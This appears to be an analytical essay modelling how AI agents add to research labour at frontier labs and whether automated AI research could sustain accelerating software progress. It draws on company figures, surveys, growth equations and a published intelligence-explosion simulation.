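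Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the training-compute limit with two equations for capability C:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first equation, but in the second they help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose training compute T stays at 100. Under the second equation, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the lab has more training compute. This equation is deliberately extreme, but it shows how automated researchers could produce many better algorithms without producing more capable models.

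Cunningham and colleagues also reply that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expects to have four times as much training compute next year has little reason to improve this year's smaller run. If large-scale algorithms were easier to find, researchers might already know designs for far more capable systems that nobody had enough compute to train. They don't seem to know of any, perhaps because they have no incentive to look for designs they can neither use nor test. If compute stopped growing, or if a lab told AI researchers to improve models with a fixed amount of compute, the search could shift to methods that suit small runs.

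The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which gives this reply some support. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from replacing the LSTM. The gain is also far larger than the MIT-led study's small-scale rate of 1.5x a year, which compounds to only 17x over seven years. It shows that the training time needed to reach a fixed, modest target can keep falling as training runs shrink. But some of the methods may have come from labs with much larger budgets, and reaching an old level of capability with less compute is easier than reaching a new one with the same compute.

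### Recent progress with little extra compute

The best recent evidence at the frontier is that capabilities rose over the year to early 2026 even though training compute grew little. Ho attributes this rise more to better data than to scale-dependent algorithms. But the labs' total compute kept growing, so they could still run more experiments and generate more data. This period is therefore more informative about the training-compute bottleneck than about the need for experiments.

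DeepSeek came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. This shows that a company with less compute can catch up quickly, but DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and may have relied heavily on distillation, advantages that a lab at the frontier would not have.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2026 METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that their own work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

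The agents' budget covered the graphics processors for their experiments as well as running the agents themselves, so a shortage of experiment compute is unlikely to explain why their progress levelled off. They probably ran out of improvements they could find. The published curve comes from a single run on one narrow task, but it suggests that the quality of automated labour was still the limit for some research problems in 2026.

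## How fast automated research labour is growing, and what it is worth

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research work they give to AI agents. Agent use is growing far faster than research staff or compute, but most of the figures measure running time, dollars or lines of code rather than research labour. To convert them into labour, we need to know how much human work an hour of agent time replaces. We also need to know how long this growth can last.

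### Agent use at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI work with coding agents, AI systems that can write code, run it and fix errors for hours at a time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this total includes agents that other agents start, and many agents can run at the same time. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as "researchers".

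OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives newer figures. By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the August figure, because people don't work every calendar day. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, the October figure is 5.7 × 7/5, or about 8 agent-workdays per human workday. If they work six days, it is about 6.7.

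Spending on agents also rose quickly. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges outside customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures.

| Daily spending per researcher, 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

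Epoch AI estimated in early October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Median spending then rose by only 62% from September to October, while spending at the 90th percentile slightly more than doubled. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports almost as fast growth over a longer period, with agent output for the typical research employee rising 124-fold between December and August, doubling about every five weeks.

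The rise has been uneven. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that median spending stayed near $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single new model caused much of the jump. Some of the extra spending may also reflect a higher price per hour of work rather than more hours.

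Researchers are also running more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds ran at least four at a time and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

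Claude's share of code is a poor measure of growth because it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 80% to 100% is an increase of only a quarter, even if the amount of useful work Claude does grows tenfold. The amount of code has no such limit, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Taken literally, these figures mean that the code Claude didn't write, at most 20% of the total, could still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. But that remainder includes code that other software generates automatically, and Anthropic's records miss some of the code Claude writes. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

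### How long agent use can keep doubling

Doubling every month comes to about 4,100x a year. After a year at that rate, the median OpenAI researcher's spending would rise from $2,400 to $9.8 million a day. A thousand such researchers would use almost $10 billion of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

The supply of agent time depends on how much compute a lab has for research, what share of it the lab gives to agents, and how much agent time each unit of compute provides:

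agent-hours = research compute × agents' share × agent-hours per unit of compute

Most of the recent growth probably came from agents using a larger share of research compute, because total compute has grown too slowly to explain it. But that share can't exceed 100%. If agents used 1% of a lab's research compute and their use doubled every month, they would need all of it in less than seven months. Starting from 0.1%, they would need all of it in about ten months. Even if research compute also grew 3x a year, agents starting from 1% would reach the limit only about a month later.

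The practical limit is lower because the lab also needs chips for experiments. Once the lab fixes the split between agents and experiments, agent time can grow only as fast as growth in research compute and improvements in agent efficiency allow.

Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Agentic inference means running models that work through long tasks, and computing capacity is measured in 8-bit operations, as it is for H100-equivalents. The two can grow at different rates because running an agent often depends more on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of inference performance, so the estimate covers how much agent work the chips could do, not how many agents the labs run or how good they are.

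Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives a gain of about 1.8x a year in agent work per unit of computing capacity. If a lab achieves the same gain while its research compute grows 3x a year, and the share of that compute used to run agents stays constant, its supply of agent time can grow about 5.3x a year. This is only a rough guide to later years, because much of a single year's gain may come from one generation of chips. More efficient models would raise the rate, and models that think longer or need more compute to run would lower it.

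Growth of 5.3x a year would still be about twice as fast as the leading labs have expanded their staff. But with r = 1 and experiment compute growing 3x a year, research labour would have to grow about 10x a year for software progress to match the recent growth in training compute. Once agents do nearly all the work, an hour of agent time would have to become about 1.9 times as valuable each year to make up the difference.

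### Converting agent time into labour

Suppose a lab uses *a* agent-workdays for every human workday, and each is worth a fraction *q* of a human workday. Its total research labour is then

human labour × (1 + aq)

With the August ratio of 3.1, total labour is 1.3 times human labour if q = 0.1 and 4.1 times if q = 1. The next table extends the calculation to May and October. Assuming five-day weeks, agent use is 0.7 agent-workdays per human workday in May and 8 in October.

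| Worth of an agent-workday, q | Labour in May | August | October | Growth from May to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01x | 1.06x | 1.16x | 1.1x |
| 0.1 | 1.07x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.7x |
| 0.3 | 1.2x | 1.9x | 3.4x | 2.8x |
| 1 | 1.7x | 4.1x | 9.0x | 5.3x |

Agent time grew 11-fold in every row, but total labour grew much less. When q is small, people still do most of the work, so a large increase in agent time raises total labour only modestly. If q rises as models improve, labour grows faster than the table shows.

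The value of q also varies greatly between tasks, and it can exceed 1. In one case Anthropic describes, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, instead of the two to three days it would normally have taken. Assuming a single agent and an eight-hour workday, the agent's time was worth 8 to 12 times a person's. At the other extreme, an agent might spend eight hours watching a training run that a person would have checked with a few glances.

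The formula also leaves out the time people spend supervising agents. Suppose setting up and checking each agent-workday takes 24 minutes, a twentieth of an eight-hour workday. A researcher with eight agent-workdays per day would spend 3.2 hours supervising and have 60% of the day left. At q = 0.1, total labour would be 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4 times human labour, instead of 1.8. With 20 agent-workdays, supervision would fill the whole day.

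Anthropic already has this problem, since its staff now produce code faster than people can review it. It uses Claude for some of the reviewing. In a retrospective test, an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Automation can therefore reduce the work of supervision, but people still have to deal with what it misses.

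Cunningham and colleagues note that when agents can do only some parts of research, extra inference compute becomes less valuable if it grows much faster than human labour. An estimate of q based on researchers running one agent each could be much too high when they run twenty each.

### What researchers think agents are worth

The best-known estimate of how much AI raises productivity inside a lab comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. It told them to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Estimates of whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration rely on reported gains of this kind.

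Anthropic thinks the real gain in March was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. People may remember the hour an agent took to write a working program and forget the afternoon they spent correcting another one. They also can't know exactly how long the same work would have taken without AI.

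OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

These answers imply a smaller gain than 4x. Suppose 60% of a team's staff, working with agents, would produce as much as the whole team without them. If each remaining person uses as many agents as before, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). If the remaining staff also take over their departed colleagues' agents, the agents add the equivalent of 40% of the original headcount, a gain of 1.4x.

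The answer about compute implies a slightly larger gain. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort and compute two-thirds, losing 30% of compute reduces effort to 79% of what it was (0.7^(2/3)). Labour would have to double to compensate. Together, the two answers suggest that agents multiply research labour by roughly 1.4 to 2. At eight agent-workdays per human workday, that puts q between 0.05 and 0.13.

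This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical question. If some respondents imagined falling back on older agents rather than none, their answers understate the total contribution of agents. Researchers may also be unwilling to give up colleagues for reasons other than output. But respondents had to weigh agents against resources they know well, which may be easier than imagining how much work they would have done without AI.

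Infobae reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. For those 27, the agents seem to be worth at least as much as the engineer's help. If that help is worth a full workday, aq is at least 1 and labour at least doubles. The sample is small, but the result is close to the upper end of the range from the trade-off questions. All three surveys fit with large gains for individual researchers, though the two at OpenAI suggest that most agent-hours are worth far less than a human hour.

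### How well agents do research tasks

Tests of completed work rely less on researchers' impressions. From March to October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated to take four to eight hours.

An agent with a 46% success rate can save less than 46% of the work, because someone has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining and checking take half an hour. Delegating it saves an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5, or about 0.9 hours. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half, the researcher loses time on average. Over the six months covered by the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

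Success also depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder problems, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, which would make the agents seem to improve faster than they did.

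Anthropic compared human researchers with Claude agents on the open-ended problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

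If the two people worked about 80 hours in total, they closed 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, while the agents closed 0.12. By this crude measure, an agent-hour was worth about 0.4 of a human hour. The true figure could be higher, because the later part of the gap was probably harder to close and the people might never have reached 97%. But the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which reduces its practical value. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it, which are the parts of research where human judgement still seems most useful.

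Agents do especially well when they can test many ideas against a clear score. In another Anthropic test, models had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Most production code doesn't leave room for a 52-fold improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up in real training.

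The value of agents on such problems also depends on how much work they have already done. In the NanoGPT experiment that METR (2026) used to illustrate the expenditure horizon, a new measure of agents' ability, returns to agents' work fell much faster than returns to human work. So the same agent's q could be above 1 for the first hour on a problem and close to zero for the hundredth.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That sample favoured the models because it contained only human mistakes. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only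 about 20% of the time. A model that often corrects bad decisions could therefore still make research worse if people let it overrule their good ones.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Even accurate estimates of time saved on individual tasks can overstate the effect on research. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains why. If agents speed up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

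1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

People also use agents for work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to them for four years. Counting them as four years of research labour overstates how much they helped the company build better models.

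Measures of research activity have a similar problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew substantially over that period, so it can't attribute all of the increase to agents. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more discoveries, especially if agents make it easy to test weak ideas.

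A better measure would be the share of important ideas that came from AI, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report AI's share of technical advances. OpenAI has begun to collect this kind of evidence by interviewing its researchers. Those in pre-training credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had found key insights, and another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

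These interviews suggest that agents have mainly added labour for implementing and testing ideas. That can still speed up research if researchers have more good ideas than they can test. But the interviews may understate how much agents contribute to the ideas, because people may not know where an idea came from after a long exchange with an agent, and they have reason to remember their own part more clearly.

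Progress in model capabilities would be the most relevant evidence, but it responds slowly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different models and periods.

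A large gain in research labour could still be hard to see in these numbers. If agents doubled research labour while experiment compute stayed the same, and labour had a third of the weight, research effort would rise by 26%. With λ = 0.5, software progress would immediately speed up by 12%. If software accounted for half of the growth in capabilities, the index would then rise only 6% faster. If the 4x estimate were right, the index would rise about 13% faster under the same assumptions.

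Agents began running for more hours than people work only in June 2026, so much of the research behind the models in OpenAI's figures came before the heaviest use. METR points out that any acceleration in capabilities appears only after a developer has built the better models. Attributing that acceleration to research done by AI would also require separating it from the effects of human research and additional training compute.

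## When automated labour drives its own growth

AI companies have so far increased their automated research labour mainly by giving agents more compute. Once agents do much of the research, their own work also increases this labour, because each gain in efficiency adds to the labour available to find the next one.

### Closing the loop

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research work. The lab divides its research compute between experiments and AI researchers in fixed proportions, so both grow at the same rate, g_c. Suppose also that whenever algorithmic efficiency triples, a given amount of compute can do three times as much research work. Automated labour then grows at

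g_L = g_A + g_c

If labour has weight s in research effort and experiment compute has the rest, effort grows at

g_R = s(g_A + g_c) + (1 − s)g_c = s g_A + g_c

In the long run efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so g_A = r(s g_A + g_c). Solving for g_A gives

g_A = r g_c / (1 − rs)

as long as rs is below 1. With r = 1, a labour weight of one third and compute growing 3x a year, efficiency grows at a rate of 1.10 / (2/3) = 1.65, or 5.2x a year. Automated labour grows at 1.65 + 1.10 = 2.75, or about 16x a year.

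Growth in compute alone would keep efficiency growing at a rate of 1.10. This efficiency growth supplies more labour, which adds a third of that rate, or 0.37. The extra growth supplies still more labour, which adds a third of 0.37, and so on. Because each addition is a third of the one before, together they raise the growth rate by half. The product rs, here one third, is the strength of this feedback loop.

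At 5.2x a year, software efficiency would grow faster than training compute, which has grown about 4.5x a year. But growth would speed up gradually. If λ and β are both 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and efficiency is growing 3x a year when the loop closes, the pace reaches 3.6x after one year, 4.1x after two and 4.5x after three. These figures leave out any jump in labour at the moment of automation, which would temporarily speed up growth further.

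### Faster than compute, but not self-sustaining

In the following table, research compute always grows 3x a year.

| r | Labour weight, s | Loop strength, rs | Efficiency growth | Automated labour growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 1.9x | 5.8x |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 4.3x | 13x |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 5.2x | 16x |
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 | 6.4x | 19x |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 730x | 2,200x |
| 3.5 | 1/3 | 1.17 | keeps rising | keeps rising |

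With a labour weight of one third, software eventually outpaces training compute if r is above 0.94. An r of 1 is only just above that threshold, and lowering the labour weight to 25% would reverse the result. Slower growth in research compute would also reverse it. If research compute grew only 2.5x a year, efficiency would grow 4.0x a year.

None of this growth is self-sustaining unless rs exceeds 1. To see why, put the closed loop into the equation for how the pace of progress changes:

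growth rate of g_A = λ g_c + (λs − β) g_A

If the lab stops adding compute, the first term disappears. The pace then rises only if λs is greater than β, or equivalently if rs > 1. With a labour weight of one third, r would have to be above 3. With r = 1, freezing compute would reduce efficiency growth to 2.5x in the first year, 2.0x in the second and 1.5x in the fifth, even if the AI researchers keep improving.

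But the row for r = 2 shows that progress can become extremely fast without being self-sustaining. Efficiency would at first grow 9x a year, and with λ = 0.5 it would be growing 21x a year after one year and about 120x a year after three. I wouldn't take these figures literally, because they assume that labour keeps its weight even as it outgrows experiment compute many times over. If ρ is −0.2 instead of zero, the weight falls from 33% to 17% once labour has grown 100-fold relative to experiment compute. At r = 1, that lower weight reduces efficiency growth from 5.2x to 3.7x a year.

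The loop is only partly closed today, and OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. If AI systems supply a fraction w of research labour, the strength of the loop is rsw. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply that agents multiply labour by 1.4 to 2, so w is between 29% and 50%. With r = 1 and s = 1/3, the strength is then 0.10 to 0.17. At the upper end, with staff growing 2.5x a year, efficiency would eventually grow 3.6x a year, compared with 2.8x without AI. However, w would rise, because automated labour grows faster than staff.

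### How much labour an efficiency gain buys

The derivation assumes that training costs and running costs fall together. Since measured efficiency covers only training, it has to be converted into labour.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden infer that a 4x gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of between 2 and 4. They base this on the Chinchilla results on how to divide compute between model size and data. But a lab can also use the gain to train a better model. They estimate that a 2x gain in efficiency, which doubles effective training compute, improves AI researchers as much as quadrupling their number. This estimate draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and they call the conversion from efficiency to labour speculative.

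If labour grows at φg_A + g_c, where φ is the value of an efficiency gain in labour, the strength of the loop becomes φrs. With r = 1 and s = 1/3:

- φ = 0.5: efficiency grows 3.7x a year
- φ = 1: 5.2x
- φ = 2: 27x

The low value keeps software slower than training compute, and the high value would make it several times as fast. The conversion therefore matters about as much as r, but there is much less evidence on it.

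In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency from running efficiency. Better running efficiency gives the lab more AI labour, which can improve both training and running methods. This adds a second feedback loop to the one through better models, and together they can pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even when neither would alone. But if cheaper AI labour stops helping with research on training, models could keep getting cheaper to run without getting more capable.

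### When better AI pays for more compute

The analysis so far has assumed that compute grows at a fixed rate set outside the loop. In practice, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies spend on chips. Suppose this makes research compute grow m times as fast as efficiency. Research effort then grows at (s + m)g_A, and the combined loop sustains itself if r(s + m) > 1. With r = 1 and s = 1/3, m must be above two thirds, so each tripling of efficiency would have to pay for slightly more than a doubling of research compute.

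That doesn't seem impossible for a single company. Frontier labs' revenue has grown about 3x a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But outside investors provide much of the labs' funding, and their expectations can change without any change in the models. Nobody has measured how much more money a given improvement in capability attracts. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop that needs no new algorithms, in which more capable models bring in money for larger training runs, which produce more capable models. They expect loops through the economy to be slower than the loop through software, and leave them out of their calibration.

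### A test that uses measured capabilities

The calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) doesn't require AI to do all the research. It asks how much research effort rises when a lab gets a better model, and combines that with two other quantities. An acceleration is self-sustaining if

r × (rise in effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

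ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1. For the last term, they use the slope, about 6.5, from a regression of ECI on the logarithm of training compute across many models. They assume that multiplying efficiency by some factor raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by the same factor. So tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × 1.10, or about 7 points.

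With these values, only the middle term is unknown, and its threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. This raises research effort by 1%, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency, so the loop exactly sustains itself.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic launched the earlier model alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, so they start from 1x. For the later date they use the 4x gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. A rise from 1x to 4x over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required effort to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

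AI research was therefore not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is probably too high, which strengthens this conclusion. But they expect the return on each point to be rising, so a past average can't rule out an acceleration soon.

### How well the calibration holds up

The result depends most on the assumed growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grows 10x a year while research effort grows 3x, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

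An opposite problem makes the estimate too high. People reported how much more they themselves produced, which is a gain in labour, and labour is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note this but still apply the full 4x. With a labour weight of one third, 4x the labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and the estimate falls from 9% to about 3% per point.

| Loop strength | r = 1 (efficiency growing 3x) | r = 2.1 (efficiency growing 10x) |
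|---|---|---|
| 4x gain applies to all research effort | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4x gain applies to labour only | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one of the four combinations is above 1, and it depends on both the high value of r and a self-reported gain that doesn't account for experiment compute. I think the bottom row is closer to the truth. Its left-hand figure, 0.19, is also close to the 0.10 to 0.17 that came from asking OpenAI's researchers what they would trade for their agents.

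The 9% estimate also combines figures for two different models. Researchers reported the 4x gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, the difference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 21 points and the estimate would be 7%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet already made researchers 1.2 times as productive, the original 9% estimate would fall to 7.5%.

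Comparisons over one or two points are even less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with Opus 4.8, which they put one point above Opus 4.7. In a later Epoch AI table, the gap is 1.8 points, which would raise the required gain in effort for that release from 15% to about 32%. The 90% interval for each model is about four points wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The slope of 6.5 needs checking too, since models released at different times differ in more than compute. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times as much compute. It scores 15 points higher in Epoch AI's table, a slope of 6.6. But the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scores only 14 points higher, a slope of 3.5. At that slope the threshold would be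 29%. The small models' scores are especially uncertain, so this check is rough.

The slope can also be used to check the assumed growth rates against the index. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and efficiency 3x, the frontier should rise by 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10), or 17 points a year. It has risen by about 14. If efficiency instead grows 10x a year, the predicted rise is 25 points, which is far too high, but it falls to 15 if training compute doesn't grow. The high value of r therefore fits a period like the year to early 2026, when training runs grew little, better than it fits the longer trend.

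An average can understate recent growth. If the gain in labour went from 2x to 4x over the last four ECI points, labour would have risen 17% per point and effort about 6%, twice the average. Effort growth would still be below the 15% threshold, but close to the 7% one.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the middle term can also be estimated from spending. They treat the effective number of AI researchers as inference compute multiplied by a quality adjustment. From a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running models, they infer that each ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more inference compute. The rise in effort per point is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. No lab publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, so coding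 agents used at most 1% of that compute at the start.

If AI did all the research work and inference took a third of the budget, effort would rise by 5% to 10% per point. The strength of the loop would be 0.3 to 0.65 with r = 1, and 0.7 to 1.4 with r = 2.1. The same figures imply that φ, the labour value of an efficiency gain, is about 1 to 2, because a unit of log efficiency is worth 6.5 points. That range includes the value in the closed-loop derivation and the higher value Davidson and Houlden chose. But the study is old, and it measured the trade-off on tasks other than AI research.

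In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Both statements seem right, since the plausible inputs put the present loop well below the threshold, but a fully automated loop could fall above or below it.

### A simulation of full automation

Davidson and Houlden start when AI can do all AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. They hold compute fixed from then on. Labour rises in proportion to software. They measure a software improvement by how many copies of an AI researcher would be equally useful.

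Their version of the returns, r_cog, equals λα/β, where α is the weight of labour. It therefore corresponds to rs in the closed loop, with φ built into the units, and progress speeds up if it is above 1. Each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next one:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p(1/r_cog − 1))

Here p is λα, the immediate effect of extra labour on the pace. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

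| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns, r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8x, the first doubling after automation takes 11 days. At r_cog = 1.2, each doubling then takes 3.4% less time than the one before. If the returns stayed the same, the doublings would come so quickly that software would become infinite after 11 months. To prevent this, they let r_cog fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r_cog drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress slows from there.

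They measure progress in years at the recent overall pace, and they attribute half of that pace to software. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress in that year.

| Progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

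The simulation assumes no growth in compute, which makes it conservative in one respect. One variant includes the time needed to train new models, which could hold progress back. It assumes that every time the pace of progress doubles, the lab must halve the length of its training runs, and that doing so uses up one doubling of software. The results hardly change. In another variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress within one year then rises to 32%, but this variant also assumes more favourable returns and a greater distance to the limits.

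I have more doubts about the returns. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition. Much as Eth and Davidson did, they raise it to about 4, then lower it to 3 because experiment compute is frozen and to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed. They finally lower it to 1.2 because good ideas will be scarcer by the time AI automates research.

The reduction from 4 to 3 looks too small. The original estimate of 4 compares efficiency with the number of researchers, in a period when experiment compute was growing as well. The paper's formula gives labour a weight of 0.5, so if compute grew at least as fast as staff, the return to labour alone is at most half the combined return. Halving the 4 and keeping the other steps brings the median to 0.8. A weight of one third brings it to about 0.53. With the same spread around the median, the chance that progress speeds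 up after automation falls from nearly 60% to about 40% in the first case and 20% in the second. The paper's defence is that labs can't run more near-frontier experiments than before. If so, past researchers got little help from growing compute, and only a small reduction is needed.

Lower returns would reduce the first year's progress less than one might expect, because most of that progress comes from the initial jump in labour. With the other inputs at their medians and no limit on software, an r_cog of 0.8 gives 19 doublings in a year. This amounts to 2.4 years of overall progress, compared with four years if doubling times stayed constant. An r_cog of 0.53 gives 1.4 years.

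The size of that jump is therefore as important as whether growth sustains itself. When Davidson and Houlden apply their equation to a 900-fold rise in labour, they get 15x. A labour weight of one third would give about 6x, not far below the 8x they chose. In a survey they cite, five AI researchers gave answers from 2x to 20x for overall progress, averaging 5x, which implies 10x for software. But all these figures compare full automation with recent human research. If earlier AI systems have already doubled or tripled the pace, full automation will add less, and some of the easier improvements will already have been made. Davidson and Houlden raise this objection themselves, and tested the gradual variant because of it.

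They also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, so a shortage of experiments never caps progress. On the other hand, the simulation treats greater intelligence as extra copies, which may understate what more able AI researchers could find. The authors say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, and I think the simulation is most useful for showing which inputs matter.

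### Whether progress is speeding up

Epoch AI's index appears to have accelerated in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. They also came before Claude Code existed, so research by AI agents is unlikely to have caused them.

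On the scores in Epoch AI's table of models, the frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Labs adopted coding agents on a large scale in the second period, and the pace hardly changed.

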